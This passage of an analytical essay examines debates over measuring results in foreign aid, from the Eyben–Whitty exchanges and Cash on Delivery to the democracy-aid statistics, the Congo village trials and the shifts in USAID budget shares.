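In her reply, *If not results, then what?*, Melamed (2011) agreed that relationships might be enough if everyone who decides about aid were well informed, flexible, free of ego and in tune with what poor people need. But she argued that when an aid programme has no objectives defined in advance, its managers and the politicians above them can impose their own values and prejudices on it. For example, she wrote that British attempts to finance a dam at Pergau, in Malaysia, were about arms sales and had nothing to do with poverty.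 She added that donors had persisted with structural adjustment, which tied loans to spending cuts and market reforms, despite substantial evidence of harm.

These examples show that discretion is dangerous, but they show less clearly that measurement removes the danger. A minister who wanted the Pergau dam could have set a target in megawatts and met it, so only an objective about poverty would have exposed the problem. And Melamed herself says that evidence against structural adjustment existed while donors were pursuing it, so opponents could use it in their arguments but couldn't make powerful institutions listen.

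Melamed has a better example in NICE, the body the British government set up in 1999 to judge which drugs were worth buying for the National Health Service. Drug companies were among its most hostile opponents, because they preferred to supply doctors with their own marketing material. Before NICE, doctors' discretion had meant that patients' treatment depended on where they lived. NICE combined costs with evidence from clinical trials, including patients' own ratings of outcomes such as freedom from pain. Research had found that ordinary people value these outcomes differently from even well-meaning professionals.

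Melamed similarly wanted donors to ask poor people which results they wanted and count those. Her proposal answers Eyben more directly than a defence of donors' existing indicators could, because an aid official and a local organisation can trust each other without the official knowing whether the organisation's members agree with its leaders. She also thought donors could measure the strength of health systems or of solidarity within a community, instead of counting vaccines and kilometres of road.

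In his summary of the argument, *So where have we got to on Value for Money, Results etc?*, Green (2011) doubted whether overstretched agency staff could make the results approach work. Poor people are also harder to identify and question than the patients of a national health service. He thought the approach suited some kinds of work but not others. During Egypt's uprising that spring, for example, a donor could have built schools and safely reported them as results, but would have missed a historic opening for political change. Green also asked what results the results agenda itself had produced compared with other ways of running aid, which neither side could answer.

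### The exchange of January 2013

The argument returned to Green's blog two years later, in a post by Eyben and Chris Roche, another organiser of the Big Push Forward. On 22 January, in *The political implications of evidence-based approaches*, Eyben and Roche (2013) wrote that the meaning of "evidence" in aid had narrowed to proof of "what works", preferably from randomised trials. In these trials, researchers assign a programme to some people or places by lot and compare them with the rest.

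Eyben and Roche called this way of working an "anti-politics firewall". It let donors present aid as a technical service, based on objective evidence, that delivered value for money mostly without interfering in another country's politics. They linked it to the colonial idea of Africa in the 1930s as a living laboratory. People who ought to have a political voice became subjects for treatment, and nobody discussed why they were poor. Eyben and Roche wanted aid to support "transformational" change, meaning changes in power, led by local people. Outsiders who ignore power may end up serving whoever already has it. Eyben and Roche asked donors to include themselves when they analysed power, and to avoid projects that require designers to know everything in advance.

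Chris Whitty, DFID's director of research and evidence, and Stefan Dercon, its chief economist, replied the next day in *The evidence debate continues* (Whitty and Dercon, 2013). They accused the critics of setting up straw men. Nobody, they said, believed that aid could be purely technical. Some people did believe that a randomised trial could answer any question, but Whitty and Dercon thought they were wrong and treated trials as one method among many.

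Whitty and Dercon compared aid with medicine. When Whitty was training, the last senior doctors to oppose evidence-based medicine would pat him on the arm and explain that every patient was different. Those doctors lost the argument, and as evidence replaced expert opinion, he and Dercon wrote, the likelihood of dying from a heart attack fell by 40% in ten years. In their view, people who didn't use evidence would decide by opinion, seniority and anecdote instead. Whenever people in any field had begun to test experts' solutions rigorously, they argued, many had turned out not to work. Aid agencies were presumably wrong just as often, and their mistakes fell on the people least able to bear them.

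Whitty and Dercon argued that studying power and politics was compatible with testing what works. Research on reserved places for women leaders in rural India had found benefits that surprised many people. Many supporters of decentralisation and community-run programmes would also have been surprised that studies had struggled to find consistent benefits from them. Whitty and Dercon accepted that politics would always influence decisions, but they compared evidence to a map, which hikers in dangerous mountains still take even though other things also determine where they go. Critics had complained that evidence-based approaches were preoccupied with avoiding bias, and Whitty and Dercon invited them to complete the sentence "More biased research is better because…".

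This argument is a strong defence of research into what works. It is a weaker defence of logframes and quarterly indicators, because a contractor can hit every target in a programme that no researcher has tested. Marcus Jenal, a reader, similarly wrote that the critics were attacking the partly absurd effects of the current system, while the defenders were asking whether people wanted to know if aid worked.

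Eyben and Roche replied on 24 January in *Evidence and results wonkwar final salvo (for now)* (2013), and Whitty and Dercon chose not to write again. The critics agreed that patronising experts are a menace, that research needs a mixture of methods, and that everyone is often wrong. But they rejected Whitty and Dercon's comparison between problems with tested solutions, such as building bridges and eradicating cattle plague, and problems without them, such as police corruption and violence against women. They called bridges complicated but police corruption complex, because many people are involved, they disagree about what the problem is, and whatever one of them does changes the situation for the others.

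This explains why research on police corruption is difficult, and why a finding from one country may not hold in another. But it may still be possible to test an attempt to reduce corruption. The Indian reform that Whitty and Dercon cited changed who held power in villages, and researchers were able to study its effects, though Eyben and Roche found that research superficial compared with what political sociologists had written.

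Eyben and Roche had a stronger point about who decides what counts as evidence. They thought a World Bank study of community participation had exposed myths that perhaps only the Bank's staff had believed, and had left out a large body of work by sociologists and anthropologists. They wondered whether an economist had to discover something before donors would accept it. If so, some areas that Whitty and Dercon called barren of evidence were merely ones they hadn't read about. Eyben and Roche also asked whether DFID had ever hired ethnographers, as the British police recently had, to study how its rules on results and value for money changed the behaviour of its staff and partners. They thought it odd that people who wanted evidence about everything else seemed reluctant to collect it about the effects of these rules.

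Green (2013) concluded in *So What do I take Away from The Great Evidence Debate?*, published in February, that the two sides had mostly talked past each other. Whitty and Dercon had said that understanding power requires rigorous evidence, but in his view had never fully addressed whether understanding evidence also requires a rigorous analysis of power. Their move away from experts seemed to him a move from practitioners to evaluators, who are also experts. They professed respect for every discipline, but evaluators he knew told him that DFID treated randomised trials as the gold standard and other evidence as inferior. He asked Whitty and Dercon for examples of anthropological or sociological work that met their standards, and wanted them to take complex systems more seriously. He thought Eyben and Roche were too abstract and proposed too little.

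Green was most impressed by the defenders' argument that tests are most useful when they show that something everyone believed in doesn't work. He had seen colleagues at Oxfam forced to rethink their assumptions by the organisation's own reviews. He doubted whether agencies that depend on a reputation for success could withstand many such findings. Barder had described the same conflict, between improving aid and justifying it to taxpayers. About 500 readers voted on who had won, and Whitty and Dercon finished ahead by 34% to 31%.

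### Paying for the outcome and leaving the means alone

Nancy Birdsall, who wrote the foreword to Natsios's essay, concluded from it that donors should measure more of what ultimately matters and stop controlling inputs, a conclusion Natsios had not drawn. She was careful about endorsing him, telling readers they might agree or disagree, but she accepted that complicated procedures, unclear leadership and bad incentives made American aid inefficient. She wrote that donors should worry less about procedures and let recipient countries work out their own strategies for reaching shared goals.

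A few months later, she set out her view of results more fully in the Center for Global Development's *On Not Being Cavalier about Results* (2010), a reply to a journalist who had attacked DFID's new policy. She argued that meaningful results are gains in what children have learned by the end of primary school, falls in infant mortality, more hours of electricity, or more tax collected from rich households, rather than bed nets, books or roads. She was equally critical of the institution building that Natsios wanted to protect. For decades, she wrote, donors had paid expensive consultants to sit beside deputy ministers and officials to turn up for training, without asking what any of it was for.

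Birdsall and William Savedoff had already turned this view into a proposal in *Cash on Delivery*, a book the Center for Global Development published in March 2010. A donor and a government sign a public contract that sets a fixed payment for each unit of progress. The government decides how to make that progress, and the donor pays only after an independent body has checked it. A contract might offer $100 for each child above a baseline number who finishes school or passes an exam. If 10,000 more children pass, the government receives $1 million, whether it spent its own money on teachers, school meals or roads. It receives nothing for a year in which no additional children pass.

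The Center for Global Development's *Preface to the second edition* argues that a donor controls money better by verifying what it yields than by tracking where it goes. It also predicts that the contract will encourage institution building, because a government that wants to be paid has to get its own schools to work, and will have to answer to its citizens if they don't. Nobody had yet tried the scheme at the time of publication.

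The proposal removes much of what Natsios disliked. Under a contract of five years or more, the donor has no reason to check procurement, count training courses or ask for burn rates, and a ministry can take time over reform without reporting a figure every quarter. The measure is closer to what matters and is taken later, which deals with his objection to measuring the wrong things at the wrong time.

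Cash on Delivery would not satisfy Natsios completely. He complains that the Millennium Development Goals, eight targets that a UN conference adopted in 2000, measured services but not the institutions that provided them. He writes that an education ministry reaching half of its target under its own leadership would be worth far more than outsiders reaching all of it. Cash on Delivery would pay more for the outsiders' result. In the example above, a ministry that gets 5,000 more children through the exam by its own efforts earns $500,000, while one that hires foreign contractors and gets 10,000 through earns twice as much. Birdsall and Savedoff could reply that a government will avoid contractors it can't afford to keep, but this depends on politicians caring about payments several years away. They also think the scheme may be ideal for fragile states, where Natsios fears that corrupt officials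 would capture any money a donor put into the treasury.

Eyben's objection still mostly applies. In *Responding to Worries about COD Aid*, a joint post for the same think tank, Barder and his co-author (2011) called it "inescapable" that donors will have views about what they want to pay for. They thought it less intrusive for a donor to choose only the outcome than to choose both the outcome and the method. They suggested tying contracts to the Millennium Development Goals, which governments had at least agreed to, or offering a menu of outcomes. Either arrangement gives the recipient government more freedom, but that government could earn every payment for exam passes without sharing any power with its poorest citizens. Someone who agrees with Natsios can therefore welcome Cash on Delivery as a better kind of measurement, while someone who agrees with Eyben will see the same donor setting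 a new test. Irene Guijt, quoted in an LSE review of a 2015 book by the Big Push Forward's organisers, wrote that no one disputes the need to understand results and that the disputes are about who decides what gets measured.

### Comparing good programmes with each other

Dean Karlan has recently made a practical defence of measuring results. According to the Conversable Economist's *Interview with Dean Karlan* (2025), he became USAID's first chief economist in November 2022, with a staff of about 30, and resigned in February 2025 because he felt political opposition had made the job impossible. The Trump administration was dismantling the agency at the time. He described the work in Statecraft's *How to Fix Foreign Aid* in July 2025.

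Karlan starts with an ordinary meeting of ten people, each with a programme that would do some good. Because they want consensus, every programme gets a share of the money. He says all ten may be better than nothing, but they can't all be good relative to each other. A programme for refugees might offer water, savings accounts, vocational training and much else to 250,000 people when two million are eligible. Staff find it hard to cut anything from the package because they think of the people already enrolled rather than those who will get nothing.

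His answer is a benchmark that any proposal has to beat. For raising household incomes, the benchmark is often a cash gift. A fuller package of cash, training and savings, known as the graduation model, has been tested in about 30 randomised trials, and long-run earnings rose in many of them. Cash is a poor benchmark for primary schooling, so there he would use teaching methods that have repeatedly raised test scores at modest cost. Anyone is free to try a new idea, and if it consistently beats the benchmark, it becomes the new benchmark.

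Karlan shares some of the critics' worries. He has never liked rigorous evaluation done only for accountability, because it makes people afraid to try things that might fail. If a funder just wants to know whether a contractor delivered what it promised, an audit is enough. He also didn't want USAID to favour studies it had paid for. He defends using results to improve aid, but gives little support to using them to account to taxpayers. By its own count, his office moved about $1.7 billion towards programmes that were more effective or had strong evaluations. That figure measures where money went, and by Karlan's own standards it would take further evidence to show how much better off anyone was.

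The benchmark also works only after someone has chosen the goal. Karlan's office told colleagues that its job was not to choose between health, education and food security, and Congress had already settled much of that. A later Center for Global Development post, *Cost-Effectiveness is Not Enough. Aid Must Be Transformational*, goes further, calling cost-effectiveness "a ratio, and not a vision" and arguing that donors should put economic growth first. Its author searched a register of trials for words such as "income" and "productivity" and found that only about a third of the completed trials in poorer countries measured outcomes directly tied to growth. A keyword search is a rough method, but the result is consistent with the worry that researchers study what they can randomise.

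Politicians also used their discretion much as Melamed feared when they closed USAID, even though the agency had an office with ample evidence on effectiveness. In August 2025, in the Center for Global Development's *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Karlan discussed an interview with Jeremy Lewin, an official who had helped carry out the cuts. Lewin said the cost-cutting team had not found much fraud at the agency. Karlan concluded that the administration had closed USAID simply because it disagreed with the agency's work.

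CARE, a large relief and development charity, has since tried to include the critics' concern in the case for measuring results. Its *A new rule for global development* proposes that agencies redesign any programme that isn't delivering more impact per dollar in the place where it operates. That judgement would draw on rigorous evidence, cost data and the views of the local governments and communities affected. The rule will be hardest to apply when a trial finds no effect but the community wants to keep the programme.

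## Can institution building be measured?

Natsios says that transformational programmes are the hardest to measure, but he does not separate the difficulties involved. The invented health office has at least four. No agreed figure shows whether an office works well. The office may take six or seven years to improve. Any improvement may be due to a new finance minister or a good harvest rather than the programme. The district's officials also have to want the change.

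Delayed results are mostly a problem for annual reporting, because an evaluator who comes back later can see what earlier reports missed. But nobody can observe whether the office can survive without aid until the aid ends. There is no agreed measure partly because indicators cost money to develop, and partly because of a disagreement about what the office is for, which more research won't settle.

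An annual report also can't separate the effect of aid from other causes acting at the same time. Researchers can often do this by comparing many places, but they can't for a single event in a single country, such as the writing of a constitution, so measurement there is limited in principle.

The need for consent, which Natsios stresses, makes outcomes unpredictable but doesn't prevent measurement. Some unpredictable outcomes are easy to observe, such as whether a parliament passes a land law. The need for consent does affect who is responsible for the outcome. It would be unfair to fire an adviser because parliament voted no, and an adviser who expects to be fired for that will choose safer work. That is a good reason not to make the vote her target, but the agency can still record the result.

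### Counting schools in Afghanistan

After 2001, USAID and the US Defense Department argued about how to measure progress in Afghan education. According to Natsios, tribal chiefs allied with the United States asked for schools, and the American military built them quickly. USAID was slower. Its staff consulted community groups, asked the education ministry to approve each site, and tried to prepare the ministry to staff the schools and pay their running costs. They also made the main contractor, Louis Berger, use the few Afghan building firms that existed so they would gain experience.

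Construction fell behind schedule. Jack Bell, whom the Defense Department had sent to Kabul to lead a reconstruction group, accused USAID of mismanagement. He complained that the programme was not meeting its quarterly indicators, that the schools cost too much and that the contractor had supervised the Afghan firms badly. Natsios replies that the schools were expensive because they could withstand earthquakes and were accessible to disabled pupils, as a new American law required.

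Defense and USAID officials took their argument over how to measure the education programme to working-group meetings of the National Security Council. Defense officials wanted to count the schools built, while USAID's officers proposed four other figures. Natsios concedes that USAID's figures were of limited use too, because they didn't show whether children were learning or whether the ministry could carry on after the agencies' technical and management support ended. He calls these two outcomes the programme's ultimate objectives.

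| Possible measure | Who wanted it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schools built | Defense Department | Buildings without teachers or pupils |
| Children in school | USAID | Children who attend and learn nothing |
| Share of girls among pupils | USAID | The same |
| Textbooks in classrooms | USAID | Books that nobody uses |
| Trained teachers who are paid and turn up | USAID | Whether anyone will pay them once donors leave |
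| Reading scores for a sample of pupils | Nobody | Whether the ministry can run the schools |
| Schools still open and staffed two years after support ends | Nobody | Little, but the answer comes too late to correct the project |

Natsios tells this story to show what goes wrong when managers bring quantitative measurement to nation building. But his own officers also wanted numbers, and better ones, and the two missing measures are numbers too. Somebody could have tested pupils' reading within a year or two. Only the measure in the last row could not be taken until the aid ended, and even for that one, the share of teachers' pay that the ministry met from its own revenue would have given an early, rough indication.

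Natsios also reports that the ministry often failed to staff the schools the military had built and people used the buildings for other purposes, which angered the local population. This is plausible, but his source is an email from one USAID officer, and Natsios himself was running the agency during the dispute. He does not say how many schools were empty, although a visitor could have counted them.

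### Twenty years of democracy aid

Natsios's best evidence that slow political work produces results is a statistical study of twenty years of spending on democracy and governance. Jerry Hyman, the head of USAID's democracy office, proposed the study while Natsios ran the agency. USAID paid for it, and political scientists at Vanderbilt University and the University of Pittsburgh carried it out.

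Natsios describes data from 1985 to 2005, but the published analysis covers a shorter period. Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and Seligson (2007), in *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2003*, used 38,822 budget records to work out what USAID had spent on democracy in 165 countries. A follow-up report added data for 2004.

They measured democracy with two existing indices. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates each country's political rights and civil liberties, and the researchers combined its ratings into a scale from 1 to 13. The Polity IV index runs from −10, for extreme autocracy, to +10, and covers how leaders come to power, how freely people can compete for office, and what limits the chief executive faces.

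A simple comparison of countries that received aid with countries that didn't would have been misleading, because the two groups differed in many other ways. The researchers instead estimated a separate trend for each country and asked whether its score was higher than that trend predicted when it had more democracy aid. In simplified form, their model was:

A country's score is the sum of its starting level, its own yearly trend, 0.026 points for each million dollars of democracy aid, the effects of other measured influences, and an unexplained remainder.

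The other influences included economic growth, political violence, state collapse and the level of democracy in nearby countries. Aid was measured as the average of the current and previous year's funding. On the Freedom House index, each extra $1 million went with a rise of 0.026 points, or about a quarter of a point for $10 million. The average country was otherwise gaining only 0.04 points a year. On the Polity index, an extra $10 million went with a rise of just under half a point.

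The effect looks smaller at the scale on which USAID worked. The average country received $2.3 million a year, which by the same arithmetic would raise its score by 0.06. Freedom House scores move in whole points, so a mission director with a typical budget could have run an effective programme for years without seeing any change in the country's score. The researchers found the effect only because they had fourteen years of data on 165 countries, so their result supports research across many programmes but not making each mission report its own score.

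#### How long the effect took

The study supports Natsios's point about delay, though less strongly than he suggests. When Finkel and colleagues separated current from earlier aid, $1 million of aid was associated with a gain of 0.021 points in the current period and another 0.015 in the next. They found no significant effect in the period after that.

Natsios concludes that results often appear after a programme has ended. The original model couldn't show this, because it assumed a country would return to its expected path within a year of losing the money. The second report, *Deepening Our Understanding of the Effects of US Foreign Assistance on Democracy* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues, 2008), used a model that let effects build up. If USAID kept spending $1 million a year, the estimated gain was 0.020 points in the first year, 0.041 by the third and 0.050 by the fifth. An evaluation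 after one year would therefore capture about two fifths of the five-year effect, and one after three years would capture about four fifths.

They also found that democracy aid had less effect where funding was volatile, and that funding in about half of the recipient countries may have been volatile enough to weaken its effect. This fits Natsios's complaint about short programmes better than his claim that nobody can measure their results.

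#### Did the aid cause the change?

USAID might have given more to countries that were already becoming democratic. The researchers tested for this in several ways, and the effect held up each time, with estimates from 0.018 to 0.048. For one test, they needed something that would affect a country's aid without directly affecting its democracy, so they used the number of times the *New York Times* mentioned the secretary of state, or an assistant secretary, in connection with the country. Countries with more mentions did get more aid.

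This method is ingenious, but a secretary of state who takes an interest in a country may also press its government to hold fair elections. The estimated effect of aid would then include some of the effect of diplomacy. The researchers' statistical checks showed no sign of this problem, though such checks can't rule it out.

Iraq caused another difficulty because it received 31% of all USAID democracy spending in 2004 without a matching rise in its score. When the researchers included that year, the estimated effect of aid shrank, and it returned to its earlier size only when they allowed for Iraq. They argue that Iraq was an extreme case of a wider pattern, in which democracy aid achieves less where American policy is mainly about security. That explanation is reasonable, but an estimate of what the whole budget achieved has to include Iraq.

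The choice of measure also matters. Political scientists later used the same data and approach with more detailed measures of how countries run elections, and found no consistent relationship with the aid. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, wrote in a report on USAID's democracy programmes that understanding of their impact remained limited. The aid probably had a real but modest average effect on the broad indices, but which institutions it improved is much less certain.

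#### The results for separate institutions

Finkel and colleagues also divided the aid by purpose. Election aid was associated with better elections, civil society aid with better conditions for civil society, and media aid with a freer press. The results for governance and human rights were less clear, but more informative about measurement.

Governance spending, on work such as decentralisation and fighting corruption, comes closest to what Natsios means by building the institutions of a state. The first report's result for this spending was inconclusive, largely because the only suitable index, the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness, covered four of the fourteen years. The second report used new indicators and found a positive but fairly small effect. The work Natsios cares about most did at first lack a good measure, as he says, but the researchers were able to address this.

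Each extra $1 million in aid went with a 0.75-point drop in a country's human-rights rating, on a 100-point scale. The researchers doubted that this was because USAID sent more money to countries in crisis, since the result held when they tested for that. Governments may have reacted to foreign pressure by becoming more repressive. Or the aid may have strengthened local human-rights groups, which then reported more of the existing abuses. In that case, the programme was building institutions successfully, but the indicator recorded it as a failure. The second report gathered more data to explain the result, but the result persisted.

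Natsios cites this study to show that governance programmes work, and it gives him some support. But he can't also use those programmes to prove that transformational work is impossible to measure.

### Villages chosen by lot

National indices are too crude to show whether one method of building institutions works. Trials of community-driven reconstruction, which donors have used after civil wars, tested one such method more directly. Villagers elect a committee, receive training and carry out a local project. Donors hoped this would give villages more open and responsive local government as well as better clinics or roads.

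In *The impact of development impact research*, Humphreys (2025) looks back on trials he and colleagues ran with the International Rescue Committee, a relief charity, in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. A frustrating 2003 study in Sierra Leone had led him to want randomised trials. His team went there to study why people had fought in the country's war. Former fighters agreed to the survey if it asked about their welfare, and a United Nations coordinator offered helicopter access if it also covered the UN programme for returning fighters to civilian life. The team interviewed more than 1,000 former fighters and found little difference between those who had taken part in the programme and those who hadn't. But some fighters had chosen to go home without help, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these were the ones doing well or the ones doing very badly.

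In Congo, researchers divided the study area into 560 units and drew lots to decide which would get the programme. About two million people lived in units that got it and about two million in units that didn't. The trial was designed to test whether the programme made villagers more likely to participate in decisions, leaders more accountable, spending more transparent and efficient, and powerful people less able to capture the benefits.

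To measure these things, the researchers used a separate aid project that gave $1,000 to each of 560 villages. They could then observe how the villages managed the money instead of asking people whether their leaders were accountable. An evaluator could test the invented health office in a similar way, by giving it a small budget for an unplanned vaccination round and watching what the staff did without the advisers.

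Humphreys and his colleagues published their plan of analysis in advance, and many of the people involved approved it. Some had high hopes that the programme would rebuild trust and introduce democracy from below. Humphreys reports that, on one measure after another, the distribution of outcomes was identical in places with and without the programme. He describes the shock among the charity's staff as almost a grieving process.

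He adds that trials in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Afghanistan also detected no effect or had mixed results. He thinks such programmes might make sense for carrying out local projects but not for improving governance.

Trials can also show that local institutions have improved. Humphreys cites a group of studies in which communities monitored the use of natural resources, such as forests. Monitoring reduced how much people extracted, but the effect varied from place to place, and researchers could see it only by combining the studies.

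#### What the null result rules out

In Congo, villages with the programme did not differ from villages without it on these measures by the time of the study. Village life may still have changed in both groups. A critic such as Eyben might answer that social change is emergent, meaning that it arises from what many people do in response to each other and nobody can specify it in advance.

One reading of that answer is that the programme changed something the researchers hadn't thought to measure. This is always possible, but the $1,000 project was a fairly open test. If villagers had become better at making decisions together or holding leaders to account, that should have affected how they handled the money.

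The average could also hide large changes in a few villages, but Humphreys says that the whole distribution of outcomes was the same. Villages that had done unusually well because of the programme should have shown up in that distribution.

Or the change may have needed more time, which researchers can test by going back later. Humphreys mentions a trial in Liberia that gave cognitive behavioural therapy to young people at risk of violence. The results were still encouraging after ten years, mostly among a small group who had started with severe problems. Although therapy isn't institution building, the trial shows that a ten-year follow-up is feasible even in a country recovering from war.

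A better reply from critics is that the Congo programme was never the kind of change they wanted. Outsiders brought a standard package of elections, committees and training that the villages hadn't chosen. If so, the null result supports the critics. Humphreys similarly suggests that the result may be a check on the idea that outsiders can or should alter local power structures. But using the result this way means accepting that a trial can detect whether institutions changed. And if supporters of a programme can explain every null result by saying that change is emergent, no evidence could count against them. They could avoid this by stating beforehand roughly what they hope will change, by when, and whose judgement they would accept.

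The result is awkward for Natsios but not decisive, because it counts against only one way of building institutions, in villages. He is mainly concerned with ministries, courts and national policy, and researchers can't randomly assign a country's only finance ministry to receive a programme or go without. The same measurement problem arises at national level with the programme for former fighters in Sierra Leone. Humphreys points out that the programme might have made political sense even if it did nothing for the individuals who took part. If it helped to keep armed groups in the peace process, every fighter in the country benefited, including those who never enrolled, so no comparison between fighters would reveal the benefit.

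### Asking the farmers

For a long time, USAID also studied institutions through field evaluations, which required neither random assignment nor quarterly figures. Its Center for Development Information and Evaluation (CDIE) ran these evaluations, and Natsios wants to bring them back.

A survey of Asian farmers led USAID to phase out its advisory services, known as agricultural extension. The agency had modeled these services on the US Department of Agriculture and hoped they would make the Green Revolution's methods permanent.

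An extension service is an institution, with staff, training and regular procedures, so this was the kind of institution building that Natsios wants to exempt from indicators. Quarterly figures on advisers trained or farms visited could have looked good for years. The evaluators learned more by asking a better question, but they still relied on counting the answers.

There is good reason to trust the farmers' answers. People who get a free service usually have a reason to praise it, so a clear "no" is stronger evidence than a "yes". The evaluators heard the same complaint in several countries, so it is unlikely that one badly run ministry was to blame. Natsios mentions no target for farmers' approval, so the advisers had little reason to coach them. If USAID had tied each year's budget to an approval score, the advisers would have had a strong reason to coach the farmers, and the score would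 have become as easy to distort as any other indicator.

Interviews are weaker evidence of cause and effect. A farmer might have copied a new technique from a neighbour who had learned it from an adviser, and still have told the evaluators that advisers were useless. Natsios also doesn't report how the evaluators chose the farmers or what share of them said no.

CDIE had been losing staff and money since the late 1990s. In his last year at USAID, Natsios announced a plan to rebuild it. Randall Tobias, a former head of the drug company Eli Lilly, took over American foreign aid in 2006 and closed it instead. At the same time, he introduced about 400 standard indicators. When Natsios later told the head of evaluation at the OECD's aid committee that the centre had closed, the official was shocked and said its evaluations had been the international gold standard for two decades.

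By 2010 the number of standard indicators had grown to 1,100. Natsios doesn't say whether any of them recorded what recipients thought of the aid.

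## Have countable programmes displaced institution building?

Natsios relies mostly on budget figures to argue that countable work crowded out institution building at USAID. Health, where results are easy to count, rose from about 6% of American foreign aid in fiscal year 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008. Governance and the rule of law received 8% in 2009, or 4% excluding Iraq and Afghanistan. USAID's scholarships had also fallen by more than nine tenths since the 1980s. Official data confirm that health funding grew enormously and that some other work lost money. But they only weakly support his explanation, because much of the new health money came from a presidential decision to fight HIV, and some of the programmes that lost money had results as easy to count as those of the programmes that gained it.

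### What the budget figures show

In *Foreign Aid Reform*, Veillette (2007) calculated the health shares that Natsios uses. She worked for the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress. Her figure for 2008 reflects what the president had requested, not what agencies spent, because she was writing in November 2007. She also warns that sector shares are hard to follow over time, because an agency can class a water project as health, farming or environment, and because USAID had recently changed how it reported its budget.

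A sector's share of aid can also rise without other sectors losing money. The foreign aid budget in Veillette's report grew by about 43% after inflation between 1999 and 2008. Suppose a budget of $100 grows to $143 while health's share rises from 6% to 30%. Health then gets $43 instead of $6, and everything else gets $100 instead of $94.

But "everything else" includes security assistance, which rose from 36% to 44% of the total. In the same example, security rises from $36 to $63, while schools, farming, governance and other work fall from $58 to $37. So other work probably did lose money, but much of that money went to security, presumably not because its results are easy to count. The calculation is rough because the shares start in 1995 and the growth figure in 1999, and because Veillette's security category includes a fund that also pays for a good deal of development work.

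Pew Research Center's *U.S. foreign aid is plunging in second Trump administration* (2026) covers payments by all federal agencies in recent years, including military aid. Veillette worked from budget documents, so only large differences between the two sets of figures are meaningful.

| Fiscal year | Health | Governance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | about 6% | – | Aid budget (Veillette) |
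| 2008 | nearly 30% | – | Budget request (Veillette) |
| 2009 | – | 8%; 4% without Iraq and Afghanistan | Aid budget (Natsios) |
| 2024 | 21.2% | 3.6% | Payments (Pew Research Center) |
| 2025 | 23.1% | 3.4% | Payments (Pew Research Center) |
| 2024, without security aid | 28.5% | 4.8% | The same |
| 2025, without security aid | 27.3% | 4.0% | The same |

Health's share of US aid seems to have stopped growing after 2008, although the US government kept demanding results. The share rose in 2025 only because security aid fell by 60%. Health payments fell by 28%, from $15.2 billion to $10.9 billion.

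Natsios gives the governance share of the budget for only one year, which shows that it was small but not whether it had shrunk. Later figures suggest that governance funding held fairly steady in cash terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Democracy Promotion* (2017) reports that the United States had allocated more than $2 billion a year to promoting democracy over the previous decade. GAO, the congressional audit office, counted about $14 billion from USAID and the State Department for 2018 to 2023, or roughly $2.3 billion a year. Payments were $2.6 billion in 2024. Inflation reduced what this money could buy, but payments did not fall sharply until 2025, when they dropped 37% to $1.6 billion. The second Trump administration had by then given democracy promotion a lower priority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump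 Administration's Foreign Policy*. That was a political choice, which a better indicator of judicial reform would probably not have prevented.

Spending classified as governance does not always go to institution building. Governance was USAID's largest sector in 2023, but the Congressional Research Service attributes this to money the United States paid directly to Ukraine's government. Keeping a government solvent during a war is different from the slow work on courts and ministries that Natsios had in mind.

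Scholarships fell the most, but Natsios gives figures for only two points in time, and much else changed between them. The end of the Cold War removed one reason for bringing foreign officials to American universities. American aid fell in the 1990s to an average of about 0.14% of national income, its lowest level, and USAID lost 30% of its workforce between 1993 and 1996. Annual figures would show whether most of the fall in scholarships came before the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993. If it did, that law can't have caused it, although the inspector general's audits still might have.

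### Why health grew

By the early 2000s, HIV was killing about two million people a year, and generic drug makers had cut the price of treatment from more than $10,000 per patient per year to a few hundred dollars. Donors had good reason to spend more on health, even without performance indicators. In 2003 President George W. Bush promised $15 billion over five years for the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), and in 2005 he promised $1.2 billion for malaria.

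The best evidence against Natsios's explanation comes from a footnote in the report he cites, where Veillette notes that other programmes lost money while HIV funding grew between 2006 and 2008. These included basic education, farm productivity, water and sanitation, and family planning. Farm output, water taps and births are all easy to count, and Natsios himself lists family planning among the programmes whose outcomes are relatively simple to measure. If measurability had decided where the money went, these programmes should have grown along with HIV treatment.

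Natsios also quotes Laurie Garrett, a global health writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, who observed in 2007 that no lobby campaigns against dysentery and no celebrity takes up the cause of coughing babies. A child's death from diarrhoea is no harder to count than an adult's death from AIDS, but HIV had the support of activists, churches and a president, which the other diseases lacked. KFF, an American health-policy organisation, reports in *Breaking Down the U.S. Global Health Budget by Program Area* that HIV has received between 42% and 50% of the US global health budget in every year from 2017 to 2026.

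Health aid is also popular. In Voice of the People's February 2025 survey, *US Spending on Foreign Aid*, respondents were told that health aid cost $16.1 billion a year, and 64% of them, including half of Republicans, wanted to maintain or increase it. Natsios acknowledges that health aid has no organised opponents.

Congress also limits aid officers' choices. KFF explains that Congress specifies PEPFAR's funding in its annual spending bills. In Natsios's account, officers choose countable work because auditors demand numbers, but an officer whose budget is already earmarked for HIV does not have that choice. Measurability could still matter if members of Congress earmark money for HIV because they like the figures, but showing this would require evidence about how they vote.

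Some of the evidence supports Natsios. In 2004 the United States set up the Millennium Challenge Corporation to reward countries with sound economic and governance policies. Bush had pledged $5 billion a year for it by 2006, but his requests never exceeded $3 billion, and Congress kept cutting them. Some members complained that the corporation had started slowly and paid out little. Congress did penalise slow work with governments in this case, but it objected to the pace of spending, which does not measure results.

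According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has typically given more money to good governance, the rule of law and human rights than to elections. If it favoured programmes with countable results, elections should have received more, because polling stations, voters and observers are much easier to count than improvements in the rule of law.

Separating measurability from these other causes would take comparisons that Natsios did not make:

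- *Inside health.* Treating patients and strengthening a health ministry address the same diseases, appeal to the same voters and face little organised opposition, but one is much easier to count. If money moved from ministries to treatment after reporting rules became stricter, popularity and the epidemic could not easily explain it. Natsios says that institution building in health is increasingly underfunded but gives no figures.
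- *Between donors.* Natsios reports that Canadian and European agencies also turned to health, and that no European agency has as many layers of control as USAID. If health grew as fast under lighter controls, American watchdogs were probably not the main cause.
- *Between offices.* An agency could draw lots to excuse some of its country offices from annual indicators for five years and compare how they spend their flexible money. This would be the most convincing test, and it would cost very little.

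Until someone makes comparisons like these, measurability is best seen as a likely contributor to the gap between health and governance, but a poor explanation for which health programmes grew.

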